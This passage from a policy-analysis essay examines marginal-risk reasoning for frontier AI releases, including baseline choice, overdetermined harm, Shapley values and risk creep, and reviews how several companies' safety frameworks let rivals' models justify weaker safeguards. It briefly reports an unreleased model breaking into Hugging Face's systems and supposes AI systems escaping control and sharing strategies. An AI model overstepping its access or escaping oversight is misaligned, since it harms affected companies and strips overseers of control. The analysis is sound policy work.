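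That figure compares the actual world with one in which attackers have the model and defenders don't. In a world without AI, attackers would have to find the flaws by hand. If that lowered the expected damage to $10,000 per flaw, the benefit against a no-AI baseline would be $1 million. The rest of the $5 million is protection against a danger the model created.

The benefit is even smaller when the baseline is an open-weight model. Suppose defenders could have found and fixed 80 of the flaws with the open-weight model. Attackers with that model couldn't easily find the other 20 either, so the expected damage from those would still be about $10,000 each. The frontier model then adds a benefit of $200,000 a year. It would add more if defenders got it well before attackers did, or if attackers had a better model of their own.

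An analyst should count each prevented attack only once. If the harm estimate already excludes attacks that defenders would use the model to stop, adding the value of preventing them to the benefits counts them twice.

### One baseline for both risk and benefit

A developer that wants to know whether a release does more good than harm should compare the same two worlds on both sides. If B is the total benefit, H is the total expected harm, and 1 and 0 are the worlds with and without the model, then

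Net benefit added = (B₁ − B₀) − (H₁ − H₀)

B₀ and H₀ have to describe the same world. Suppose misuse would cause $6 million of harm a year without AI, $30 million with only the open-weight model, and $33 million with both the open-weight and frontier models. The benefits below are the consumer surplus figures from the contract example.

| Baseline for benefit | Baseline for risk | Benefit added | Risk added | Net |
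|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | $23 million | $27 million | −$4 million |
| Open-weight model | Open-weight model | $1.8 million | $3 million | −$1.2 million |
| No AI | Open-weight model | $23 million | $3 million | +$20 million |
| Open-weight model | No AI | $1.8 million | $27 million | −$25.2 million |

The model does more harm than good if the analyst uses the same baseline for benefits and risks, whichever baseline that is. It looks like a great success only in the third row, where the analyst measures benefits against no AI and risks against a rival model. That calculation makes sense only if attackers can download an open-weight model but customers can't. A company could make this mistake by accident if its marketing team measured how much time customers save compared with using no AI, while its safety team measured risk compared with competitors' models.

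An estimate that uses one baseline throughout still depends on which baseline it is. If harm without AI were $12 million instead of $6 million, the first row would show a net benefit of $2 million, while the second would stay negative. The second row is the relevant one for a single release, because the open-weight model will exist whether or not that release happens.

Sharing a baseline doesn't mean assuming that customers and attackers can use the alternatives equally, since a rival's closed model may refuse most attackers.

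A regulator might still mix baselines as a precaution, as French rail authorities do when they refuse to count the lives a tram saves by taking people out of cars. That can be a sensible rule for granting permission to operate, but the result no longer estimates what the model adds.

The analyst also needs a common unit to subtract harm from benefit. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at about $10 million, the figure American policymakers apply to safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head.

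Applying the same figure to the 12,000 added deaths a year in Righetti's bioterrorism scenario gives a loss of $120 billion. Subtracting this loss from the $97 billion of consumer surplus from 2024 would make sense only if both figures covered the same models, people and year. Both estimates leave AI out of the baseline, but the deaths in Righetti's scenario are worldwide and come from a hypothetical model with no safeguards, while the surplus went to Americans using the much weaker products of 2024.

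## Dividing risk among several similar models

Comparing the world with and without a model shows what that one release would change. But when several developers each make this comparison and include the others' models in the baseline, their results may not add up to the total risk from all the models.

Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and attackers who use one or the other kill 12 people a year. If one company withdraws its model, the attackers switch to the other and still kill 12 people a year. The marginal risk of each model is therefore zero, even though withdrawing both would save 12 lives a year.

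Harm like this is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. Williams and colleagues give an example from liability law, in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause the cancer mesothelioma. The owner of any one mine could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, because four of the five owners would have had to protect the worker to prevent the disease. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

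Marginal risks can also add up to more than the total. If the attackers needed both models, perhaps one to find software flaws and the other to exploit them, withdrawing either would save all 12 people. The two marginal risks would then add up to 24 deaths.

### Lebergott's railroad and canal

Stanley Lebergott applied similar reasoning to transport in *United States Transport Advance and Externalities* (1966). Shippers who counted every cost would all choose the cheaper of a railroad and a canal, so where both survived, they must have cost the same. Neither saved shippers anything while the other was available, but losing both would have left them with wagons, at a far higher cost.

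As Leunig points out, the argument works only if the railroad and the canal are perfect substitutes. Suppose three farmers each have a load to send, and the canal is much closer to some of them than to others.

| Farmer's distance from the canal | Full cost by canal | Full cost by rail | Saving from the railroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to it | $9 | $12 | $0 |
| A few miles | $12 | $12 | $0 |
| Thirty miles | $20 | $12 | $8 |

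Both the railroad and the canal have customers, but the railroad still saves $8. Lebergott's conclusion is right only for the farmer in the middle row, who doesn't care which one to use. His own article cites an 1831 account of merchants who often sent cotton by road, at much higher rates than by canal, because they valued speed and certainty.

In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy*, Fogel observed that his critics contradicted one another about whether rail and water offered the same product. Lebergott and several others said he had failed to see that they did, while Meghnad Desai said he had wrongly assumed it. Neither complaint fits his 1890 estimate very well, because he had priced the main differences, such as slow boats and frozen canals.

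AI models are imperfect substitutes too. Suppose that attackers could cause eight of the 12 deaths with either model A or model B, three only with A, and one only with B. Withdrawing only A would save three people, withdrawing only B would save one, and withdrawing both would save all 12. Neither company's marginal risk includes the eight deaths that attackers could cause with either model.

Harm from an accident with one model is less likely than harm from an attack to have happened anyway with another model, because each model's accidents happen to different people. Suppose two chatbots have a million users each and, without a certain safeguard, bad medical advice kills five people per million users. If one company has already dropped the safeguard and the other follows, deaths rise from five to ten. The second company adds five deaths, the same number it would have added if the first had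 kept the safeguard.

The railroad debate also shows that a technology can add little even when the group it belongs to adds a lot. *The Role of Transportation in U.S. Economic Development* (Herrendorf, Schmitz and Teixeira, 2012) uses a model to estimate that American living standards would have risen about half as much between 1840 and 1860 without any of the period's transport improvements, including canals, steamboats and railroads. This is compatible with Fogel's small figure for railroads, because he left the canals and steamboats in place.

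Herrendorf and colleagues also calculated that if only transport had improved, living standards would have risen by about a third as much as they did. So transport accounts for about a third of the gains if the analyst adds it before the other changes (more people, more farmland and higher productivity outside transport), and half if the analyst adds it after them. Better transport was presumably worth more once there was more to carry. With substitutes, the order has the opposite effect, and each one adds less the later the analyst adds it.

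### Three developers

Some critics of marginal risk have argued that, because there are only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. A commenter in an online debate responded with an example in which the fraction is much smaller.

Three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of building a system that could kill everyone. Whichever system gets there first is decisive. There is a 90 per cent chance that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and then everyone dies. If it is aligned, it prevents any later system from doing harm. With n developers, the chance of catastrophe is

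90% × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only one thirty-first of the total, but it differs from the other two only in its place in the table. Each developer can treat its rivals as given and correctly report that it adds 2.88 points. The three reports add up to 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points of risk that no developer has counted.

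The critics are nearly right when the risks are small and independent. If each of three systems had a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, and any escape would be a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97 per cent and the third system would add 0.98 percentage points. Two escapes are so unlikely that almost none of the harm is overdetermined.

Later developers add less when their outcomes are correlated. Frontier developers use similar technology, so they may succeed or fail together. If the three developers in the table always did so, the chance of catastrophe would be 72 per cent whether there were one, two or three of them. Similarly, if each system's 1 per cent risk came entirely from a flaw that all three shared, the total risk would be 1 per cent instead of 2.97 per cent.

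Competition can instead increase the risk that a new developer adds. If a third developer's entry makes all three hurry, and this raises the chance of misalignment from 90 to 95 per cent, the total risk becomes 94.24 per cent. The third developer's entry then adds 7.84 percentage points, rather than the 2.88 it would add if nobody hurried.

The figure of 2.88 also assumes that the other two developers would carry on regardless. Suppose that if one stopped, there would be a 10 per cent chance that both of the others stopped too. Its decision would then reduce the risk by

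10% × 89.28 + 90% × 2.88 = 11.52 points

This is four times as much as before, even though the most likely result is still that nobody follows. A developer that leaves possible agreements out of its estimate can therefore greatly understate the effect of its restraint. It could also overstate that effect, for example if its researchers would leave to work for its rivals.

A developer might well refuse to run a 72 per cent risk of killing everyone if nobody else were going to take it. Once it expects two others to go ahead, staying out achieves little and joining them may look worthwhile. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. All three developers might prefer that nobody build the system, but to achieve that they would need a way to check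 that the others had stopped.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, divides a total among the parties that produced it. An analyst lists every order in which the parties could have arrived, works out what each party adds in each order, and takes the average. Three developers can arrive in six orders, and each comes first in two of them, second in two and third in two. Each developer's share is

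(72 + 14.4 + 2.88) ÷ 3 = 29.76 percentage points

The three shares add up to the full 89.28. The method also works for unequal parties. In the example with 12 deaths, model A adds 11 if it comes first and three if it comes second, so its share is the average, seven. Model B adds nine if it comes first and one if it comes second, so its share is five.

*Shapley values* (2019), an essay that argues for using the method to measure impact, lists the four properties that define it. No other rule has all four. The shares add up to the total, equal parties get equal shares, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing. If a total has two separate parts, each party's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts.

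In one of the essay's examples, ten people each replicate and publish GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and all the damage happens as soon as the first of them publishes. The damage would be the same without any one of the ten, because the other nine would still publish, but each person's Shapley share is a tenth of the damage.

This makes the Shapley value useful for dividing blame or costs after the fact. A government that charged the makers of two equal models only for their marginal harm would collect nothing for the 12 deaths, but if it charged them by Shapley value, each would pay for six.

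The Shapley value does not measure how much the risk would fall if one developer stopped. If one of the three developers stops, the chance of catastrophe falls by 2.88 points, not by 29.76. Most of its share is reassigned to the other two, whose shares rise from 29.76 to 43.2 points each. Suppose the developer could instead keep operating and pay for a defence that lowers the total risk by five points. By Shapley value, stopping looks about six times as good as the defence, but it reduces the risk by less.

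The essay argues that people should nevertheless use Shapley values to make decisions, because a group whose members all do so gets better results. For example, twenty people might each choose between joining a project worth 100, which fails if anyone leaves, and working alone on a project worth 10. Once all twenty have joined, any one person's leaving would destroy 100 and create only 10, so they all stay, although their separate projects would be worth 200 in total. If they used Shapley values, they would all work alone, because each person's share of the joint project is only 5.

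That is good advice for the whole group but not for one member whose colleagues won't move. If only one person leaves, the total falls from 100 to 10. Similarly, the Shapley value may help AI developers negotiate an agreement, but a company that expects to act alone needs to know its marginal effect, including any effect on what its rivals do.

Shapley shares also depend on whom the analyst counts as a party, which the formula doesn't determine. If the analyst divides 12 deaths between only the two equal models, each model's share is six. If the analyst also counts the attacker, the attacker's share is eight and each model's is two, because the harm requires the attacker but only one of the two models. An analyst could reduce these shares further by adding the chip makers and cloud companies whose products the attack also required.

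It also needs an estimate of the risk for every combination of parties. With ten developers there are 1,024 combinations, including the one with no developers, and researchers can observe the outcome of only one.

### How small increases accumulate

A new model that only matches its rivals may add little risk, but frontier models usually improve on earlier ones. Suppose that misuse of AI initially kills 100 people a year, and that each of the next ten releases raises the expected number 10 per cent above its previous level.

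| Releases | Expected deaths a year | Rise over the previous release | Rise since the starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* calls this kind of growth "risk creep." The third column does not show it, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

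A limit on the percentage increase also allows more extra deaths as the total grows. The first release adds 10 deaths a year and the tenth adds about 24, yet both are within a 10 per cent limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. With a limit of 10 extra deaths per release, the total after ten releases would be at most 200, which is lower than 259 but still twice the starting level.

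Developers can also pass a test on each release by splitting an increase in risk across several releases. A model that raised risk by 21 per cent would fail the 10 per cent test, but two successive models that each raised it by 10 per cent would pass and have the same effect. The problem gets worse with more developers. If ten companies each raised the total risk by 1 per cent a month, the total would more than triple in a year. A limit on the yearly increase across all companies would remove the advantage of splitting, though the total could still grow indefinitely.

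A baseline with a fixed date, such as the pre-AI baseline of 2023, shows how risk accumulates, as in the last column of the table. To stop the increase, someone has to set a limit on the total risk. Limits on each developer's marginal risk are not enough when harm is overdetermined. A rule that let each developer add up to three percentage points would allow all three in the earlier example to continue, with an 89.28 per cent chance of catastrophe.

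If a government limits the total risk, it has to decide which developers to restrict. In the table, the first four releases bring the total to 146 deaths a year. If the limit were 150, the fifth release would exceed it even though it raises risk by the same percentage as the others. The government could block the fifth release, which would favour the developers who released first. Or it could make all five developers strengthen their safeguards and use Shapley values to divide the work. That would be possible only for closed models, because developers can't add safeguards to weights that people have already downloaded.

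## How company safety policies use competitors as a baseline

Where no government limits the total risk, each AI developer decides how far its rivals' models should affect its own safeguards. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety policy, a largely voluntary document that describes which capabilities would call for which protections. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these organisations compared, or seemed to compare, their models with competitors' models.

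| Company and date of policy | What it compares a model with | What the comparison can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The best AI of 2023, for one threshold; other developers' models | Whether a model crosses that threshold; whether to go ahead when industry-wide risk is high |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's dangerous model with weaker safeguards | How strong OpenAI's safeguards must be |
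| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | How well it protects the model's weights from theft |
| Meta, February 2025 | The world without "this particular model" | Whether the model counts as critically dangerous |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and to what level |
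| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model crosses a threshold |

The last four rows describe the policy texts that Williams and colleagues compared in October 2025. Companies revise these policies often (Google DeepMind published three versions in 16 months), so newer versions may differ.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with its competitors when they decide whether it is dangerous. OpenAI makes that decision first and considers competitors only when it chooses safeguards. Outsiders can follow OpenAI's approach more easily, because a company that weakens a promised safeguard has a change to announce, while a company whose model never crosses the danger threshold does not.

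Meta's test sets the highest bar for classifying a model as critically dangerous. A model qualifies only if a catastrophe would not happen without it. Under a literal reading, two equally capable models would both pass as safe, because attackers could use either one. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test. They also note that Meta weighs benefits when deciding how to release less dangerous models, which may lead it to release them with fewer protections. Other companies could then count those models in their own baselines and weaken their safeguards too.

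Amazon's baseline can change without anyone editing the policy. The policy's example of an existing tool is internet search, but its wording could also cover other companies' models. If it does, the baseline rises whenever someone publishes a better open-weight model.

Google DeepMind's first policy, from 2024, did not mention competitors. Its second, from February 2025, made its adoption of some protections depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that statement in September 2025, but it may still lower the security around a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

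### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and the 2025 version has a section headed "Marginal risk". It applies when another developer builds or releases a model with a "High" or "Critical" dangerous capability and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then reduce its own safeguards for that capability if it:

1. rigorously confirms what the other developer has done;
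2. judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
3. publicly acknowledges the change;
4. keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025).

The fourth condition still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If they stopped 90 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 40 per cent, OpenAI could go down to 41 per cent and still meet the condition. If every developer followed the same rule, none could fall below the least protective of them, but a single developer without such a rule could lead the others to lower their safeguards almost to its own level.

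The third condition could also increase the risk. By announcing the change, OpenAI would tell attackers that its own model had become easier to misuse and that a rival's was even easier. An announcement without details would help attackers less but also give the public less to check.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets its legal obligations, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, which mostly dated from 2023. An unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, may have reached the critical level for cyberattacks.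 The four conditions come from the old version, so the new one may change or drop them.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it adopted a much broader clause. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because the risk it added would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

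Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations by itself. Its own plans include keeping or improving its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

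Anthropic says its previous policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. This exaggerates how much the policy has changed, since the 2024 clause already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a rival. But comparison with rivals, once an exception, is now part of the policy's basic structure. Under version 3.4, it can help justify going ahead with a model even when industry-wide risk is high.

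### The AI of 2023 as a fixed baseline

One threshold in version 3.4 has a baseline that competitors' new models can't change. It concerns new kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if it could enable a well-funded team to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists, as the team would otherwise have to do. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

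Suppose a rival has already released a model that can replace those specialists, and Anthropic develops one just as good. Anthropic's model would cross the threshold if the baseline were the AI of 2023, but not if the baseline included the rival's model, because the team could already use that model instead of a specialist.

Anthropic handles automated AI research differently. One way for its models to cross the threshold for such research is to double the pace of AI progress. The policy gives an example in which computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year. Doubling that pace would produce two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement.

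In July 2026 Anthropic decided how its threshold applies when AI tools only prevent a slowdown. Suppose progress is still ninefold a year but would have fallen to threefold without AI. Ninefold progress would then have taken two years instead of one, so AI has doubled the pace compared with the counterfactual. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. It reasons that such a trend may continue without speeding up. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but AI could add a great deal to progress without crossing it.

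### Absolute risk, marginal risk and who approves

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company must describe the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk other developers' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* suggests that Anthropic could use the reports to signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptable.

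A further duty applies if Anthropic decides that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and bases a decision to go ahead partly on marginal risk. It must then describe:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment;
- the benefits of keeping its models available or developing better ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

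Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of the company's directors. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, both the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

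This is a real check, because people who don't run the company day to day have to agree. But Anthropic decides whether industry-wide risk is high and whether the argument played a major role, so it can influence whether its own decision gets checked. The Trust can also ask for an outside review of any Risk Report.

The policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A rival's risks are unavoidable only if Anthropic could not change them, so the estimate should include any chance that rivals would stop if Anthropic did.

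### When rivals raise Anthropic's standards

Competitors can also make Anthropic's requirements stricter. An appendix to the policy covers three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
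| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a rival uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which some rivals are careless or secretive. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, and a pause would hurt it most in a close race. However, Anthropic (2026) added a statement in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

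### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published a Risk Report in August 2026 that covers its models as of 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that the report considers both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk given that other developers exist. Anthropic rated the risk as low for misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, so it probably had little need to rely on the comparison with its rivals.

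Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that one of those ratings, for the risk from misalignment, had risen from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed a stronger internal model that it did not plan to release, though it was not slowing development in general.

According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given group would try to make a new biological weapon, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that the attempt would succeed, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

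These are absolute risks. To calculate marginal risks, Anthropic would also need estimates for a world with only its competitors' models. thezvi thinks the estimates are too low, partly because groups would be more likely to make an attempt if they expected it to succeed. A fixed range for the chance of an attempt can easily leave out these induced attempts.

Anthropic also describes how its work speeds up its competitors. Others train models on Claude's answers and use Claude in their AI development, Anthropic's research ideas spread, and its success attracts investment to the field. This affects the baseline because a rival's model that is good partly because of Claude would be worse in a world without Claude.

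Anthropic cites as benefits its cautious early release of Claude Mythos Preview, its support for some safety laws, its safety research and its openness about its own failures. It concludes that the benefits of its continued AI development outweigh the risks, though, as thezvi says, Anthropic can't be objective about that.

Outside researchers reviewed two sections of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication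 of their review but made no redactions. If the risk rises as models improve, Anthropic will have a stronger incentive to argue from marginal risk.

### Has any company lowered a safeguard for this reason?

It is hard to tell from outside whether a company has used a competitor as a baseline. OpenAI has promised to announce any change it makes on this basis, and Anthropic would have to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report. The clauses that Williams and colleagues quote from the other four companies contain no similar promise. Under Meta's test, the comparison would simply keep a model below the threshold.

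Some evidence suggests that Anthropic had not done so by mid-2026. It wrote in July that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones race ahead, had not yet arisen. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss came closer, since the comparison with existing open-weight models contributed to the decision. But OpenAI had also judged the model to be below its "High" threshold, so it was not waiving a safeguard its policy required.

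However, Anthropic has weakened a promise because of its competitors. Before 2026, it generally committed to specific protections for future, more dangerous models. It now recommends strong protections for the whole industry but commits to less itself. Someone checking only whether companies have switched off safeguards would miss this change, which may matter more because it concerns the most dangerous models.

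### The case for considering competitors

The argument for using competitors as a baseline is that a safeguard may achieve little if attackers can easily switch to another developer's model. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million a year. It would prevent ten deaths a year if all developers had a similar one, but only one if the others didn't, because most attackers would switch. At $10 million per life, the safeguard is worth $100 million a year in the first case and $10 million in the second. In the second case the developer could do more good by spending the $50 million on something that works whatever its rivals do, such as faster vaccine production or fixing software flaws.

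Google DeepMind makes a similar point when it says that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. It adds that a company without a leading model may have less say when governments and other companies set standards.

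This argument is plausible but hard to test, because it depends on what the company would do with its influence. The company making it also has billions of dollars at stake. And restraint may set companies back less than they fear. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff and prepare a company for future regulation. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned training run on hold, yet it had one of the two highest-scoring models that November. A much longer pause might have turned out differently.

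### When a rival's model really makes a safeguard pointless

Williams and colleagues list three conditions for using a rival's riskier model as the baseline for misuse risk. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

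An example shows how much depends on the first two. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and a rival's open-weight model will help anyone who asks. A careful company has an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 90 of them, and it is considering weaker safeguards that would stop only 30.

| Attackers who know of the rival's model and would use it | Helped under strong safeguards | Helped under weak safeguards | Added by weakening |
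|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 | 91 | 97 | 6 |
| 60 | 64 | 88 | 24 |
| 0 | 10 | 70 | 60 |

In the third row, 60 people get help from the rival's model. The other 40 try only the careful company's model, which helps 4 of them under the strong safeguards and 28 under the weak ones. The top row is the only one where the company's argument holds exactly.

Attackers might fall outside the top row for ordinary reasons. Perhaps nobody has published which models are dangerous. Running a large open-weight model also takes suitable hardware and some skill, and people may stay with the chatbot they already use.

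The argument is weaker still when the rival's model has some safeguards. Suppose every attacker tries both models, the rival's safeguards stop 20 per cent of them, and the two companies' safeguards fail independently. With the strong safeguards, 18 per cent of attackers get help from neither model (90 per cent of 20 per cent). With the weak ones, only 6 per cent do. Weakening the safeguards therefore helps 12 more attackers out of 100, even though all of them also try the rival's model. It would help none only if the careful company's weak safeguards also stopped everyone the rival's safeguards stop.

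The third condition fails if the models have different strengths, since the careful company's model would then add something however dangerous its rival's was.

Misuse is also the type of risk the argument fits best. It fits accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, poorly because the harm from accidents grows with the number of people exposed. It also fits loss of control poorly. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might exchange code and strategies, which would make them more dangerous together than separately.

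### Making the comparison in practice

Even where the conditions hold, a company must show that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues found no policy that explains how a company would show this. OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase, and Anthropic's old policy did not define a "small" one. Companies could therefore disagree about whether the six extra people per hundred in the table above would be a small increase.

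When a company compares its safeguards with a rival's, the likely mistakes all favour weaker safeguards. The company may believe the rival's exaggerated claims or overlook safeguards the rival hasn't disclosed. It may also overrate its own protections, because developers appear to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own. Competitive pressure adds to that temptation. Developers could reduce these errors by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

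Standards could fall even if every comparison were accurate. One careless developer might cause several others to weaken their safeguards at once, which Williams and colleagues call a race to the bottom. Small increases in risk could also accumulate unnoticed. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

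A company that weakens a safeguard may also face more legal liability. By introducing the safeguard, it showed that it knew about the risk, so it would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Responsibility and coordination

The critics who want to drop marginal risk altogether object mainly on moral grounds. One of their examples is a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses and whose security is so poor that it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each month. They argue that the laboratory would not be excused because another was just as careless.

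That is surely right, but a correct estimate of marginal risk leads to the same conclusion. One such laboratory has about an 11 per cent chance of causing a pandemic within a year. Two together have about a 21 per cent chance, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first. People can misuse the idea of marginal risk by assuming that the risk they add is small because others are doing the same thing.

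The objection is stronger when attackers really would get the same help elsewhere. A company can then truthfully say that withholding its model would save nobody, and the critics reply that this rarely excuses endangering lives. Both can be right. Comparing what would happen with and without the model shows the company which option leads to less harm, but blame and compensation may depend on what each company did, even if the harm would have happened anyway.

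Critics also argue that a fraction of an intolerable risk can still be intolerable. If AI had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and one developer accounted for a tenth of that risk, its share would be a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people, or 80 million expected deaths. One reply is that a developer's marginal contribution can be far smaller than its proportional share when any one of several developers would be enough to cause the catastrophe. But even a hundredth of that share would be 800,000 expected deaths, which would be hard to justify with an uncertain comparison.

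The critics' other main objection is that developers should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and a policy that treats everyone else's recklessness as fixed makes such an agreement less likely. Some defenders answer that people at these companies do their work because they think their involvement improves the chances of a good future, not because its marginal risk is small. The critics respond that they are objecting to the official use of marginal risk, whatever any individual's motives are. The defenders' answer also relies on a claim about marginal benefit, which needs evidence as much as a claim about marginal risk does.

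How hard it would be for developers to coordinate depends on what each would do if the others stopped. If each would prefer to stop too, the main problem is trust. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Promises that depend on what others do, such as those in Anthropic's appendix, can help here. If each developer would rather carry on alone and take the whole market, as in a prisoner's dilemma, promises are not enough and somebody has to enforce the agreement.

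A very high risk of extinction makes the problem more like a stag hunt, since a developer gains nothing by winning a race that kills everyone. But developers disagree about how high the risk is, and one that thinks it is low may still want to race. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safety applies only when there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company could keep the promise from taking effect. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is good enough.

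### What the EU Code of Practice allows

The European Union has partly done this. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act, treats safety and security measures separately. Commitment 5 covers safety measures, which deal with what a model does, for example by making it refuse dangerous requests. Commitment 6 covers security measures, which protect the model itself, for example against theft of its weights.

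Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code appears to let a company take open-weight models into account when choosing security measures. They find it less clear whether a company may use competitors' models to justify weaker safety measures. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the ambiguity is probably in the text itself.

There is a good reason to treat protection against theft differently from safety measures. A thief gains little by stealing weights that are no better than ones anybody can download, whereas a rival's closed model may later be withdrawn or better protected. Weaker safety measures also expose a company's own users to accidents, while weaker protection against theft mostly does not.

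Google DeepMind's clause is close to what the Code appears to permit because it concerns security and publicly available models, though a publicly available model need not be open-weight. OpenAI's clause goes further because it covers safeguards in general and any developer's model, open or closed. If European regulators decide the Code does not allow such a clause for safety measures, OpenAI could keep it in its voluntary framework but could not rely on it to meet the Code.

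## A worked estimate and how to check one

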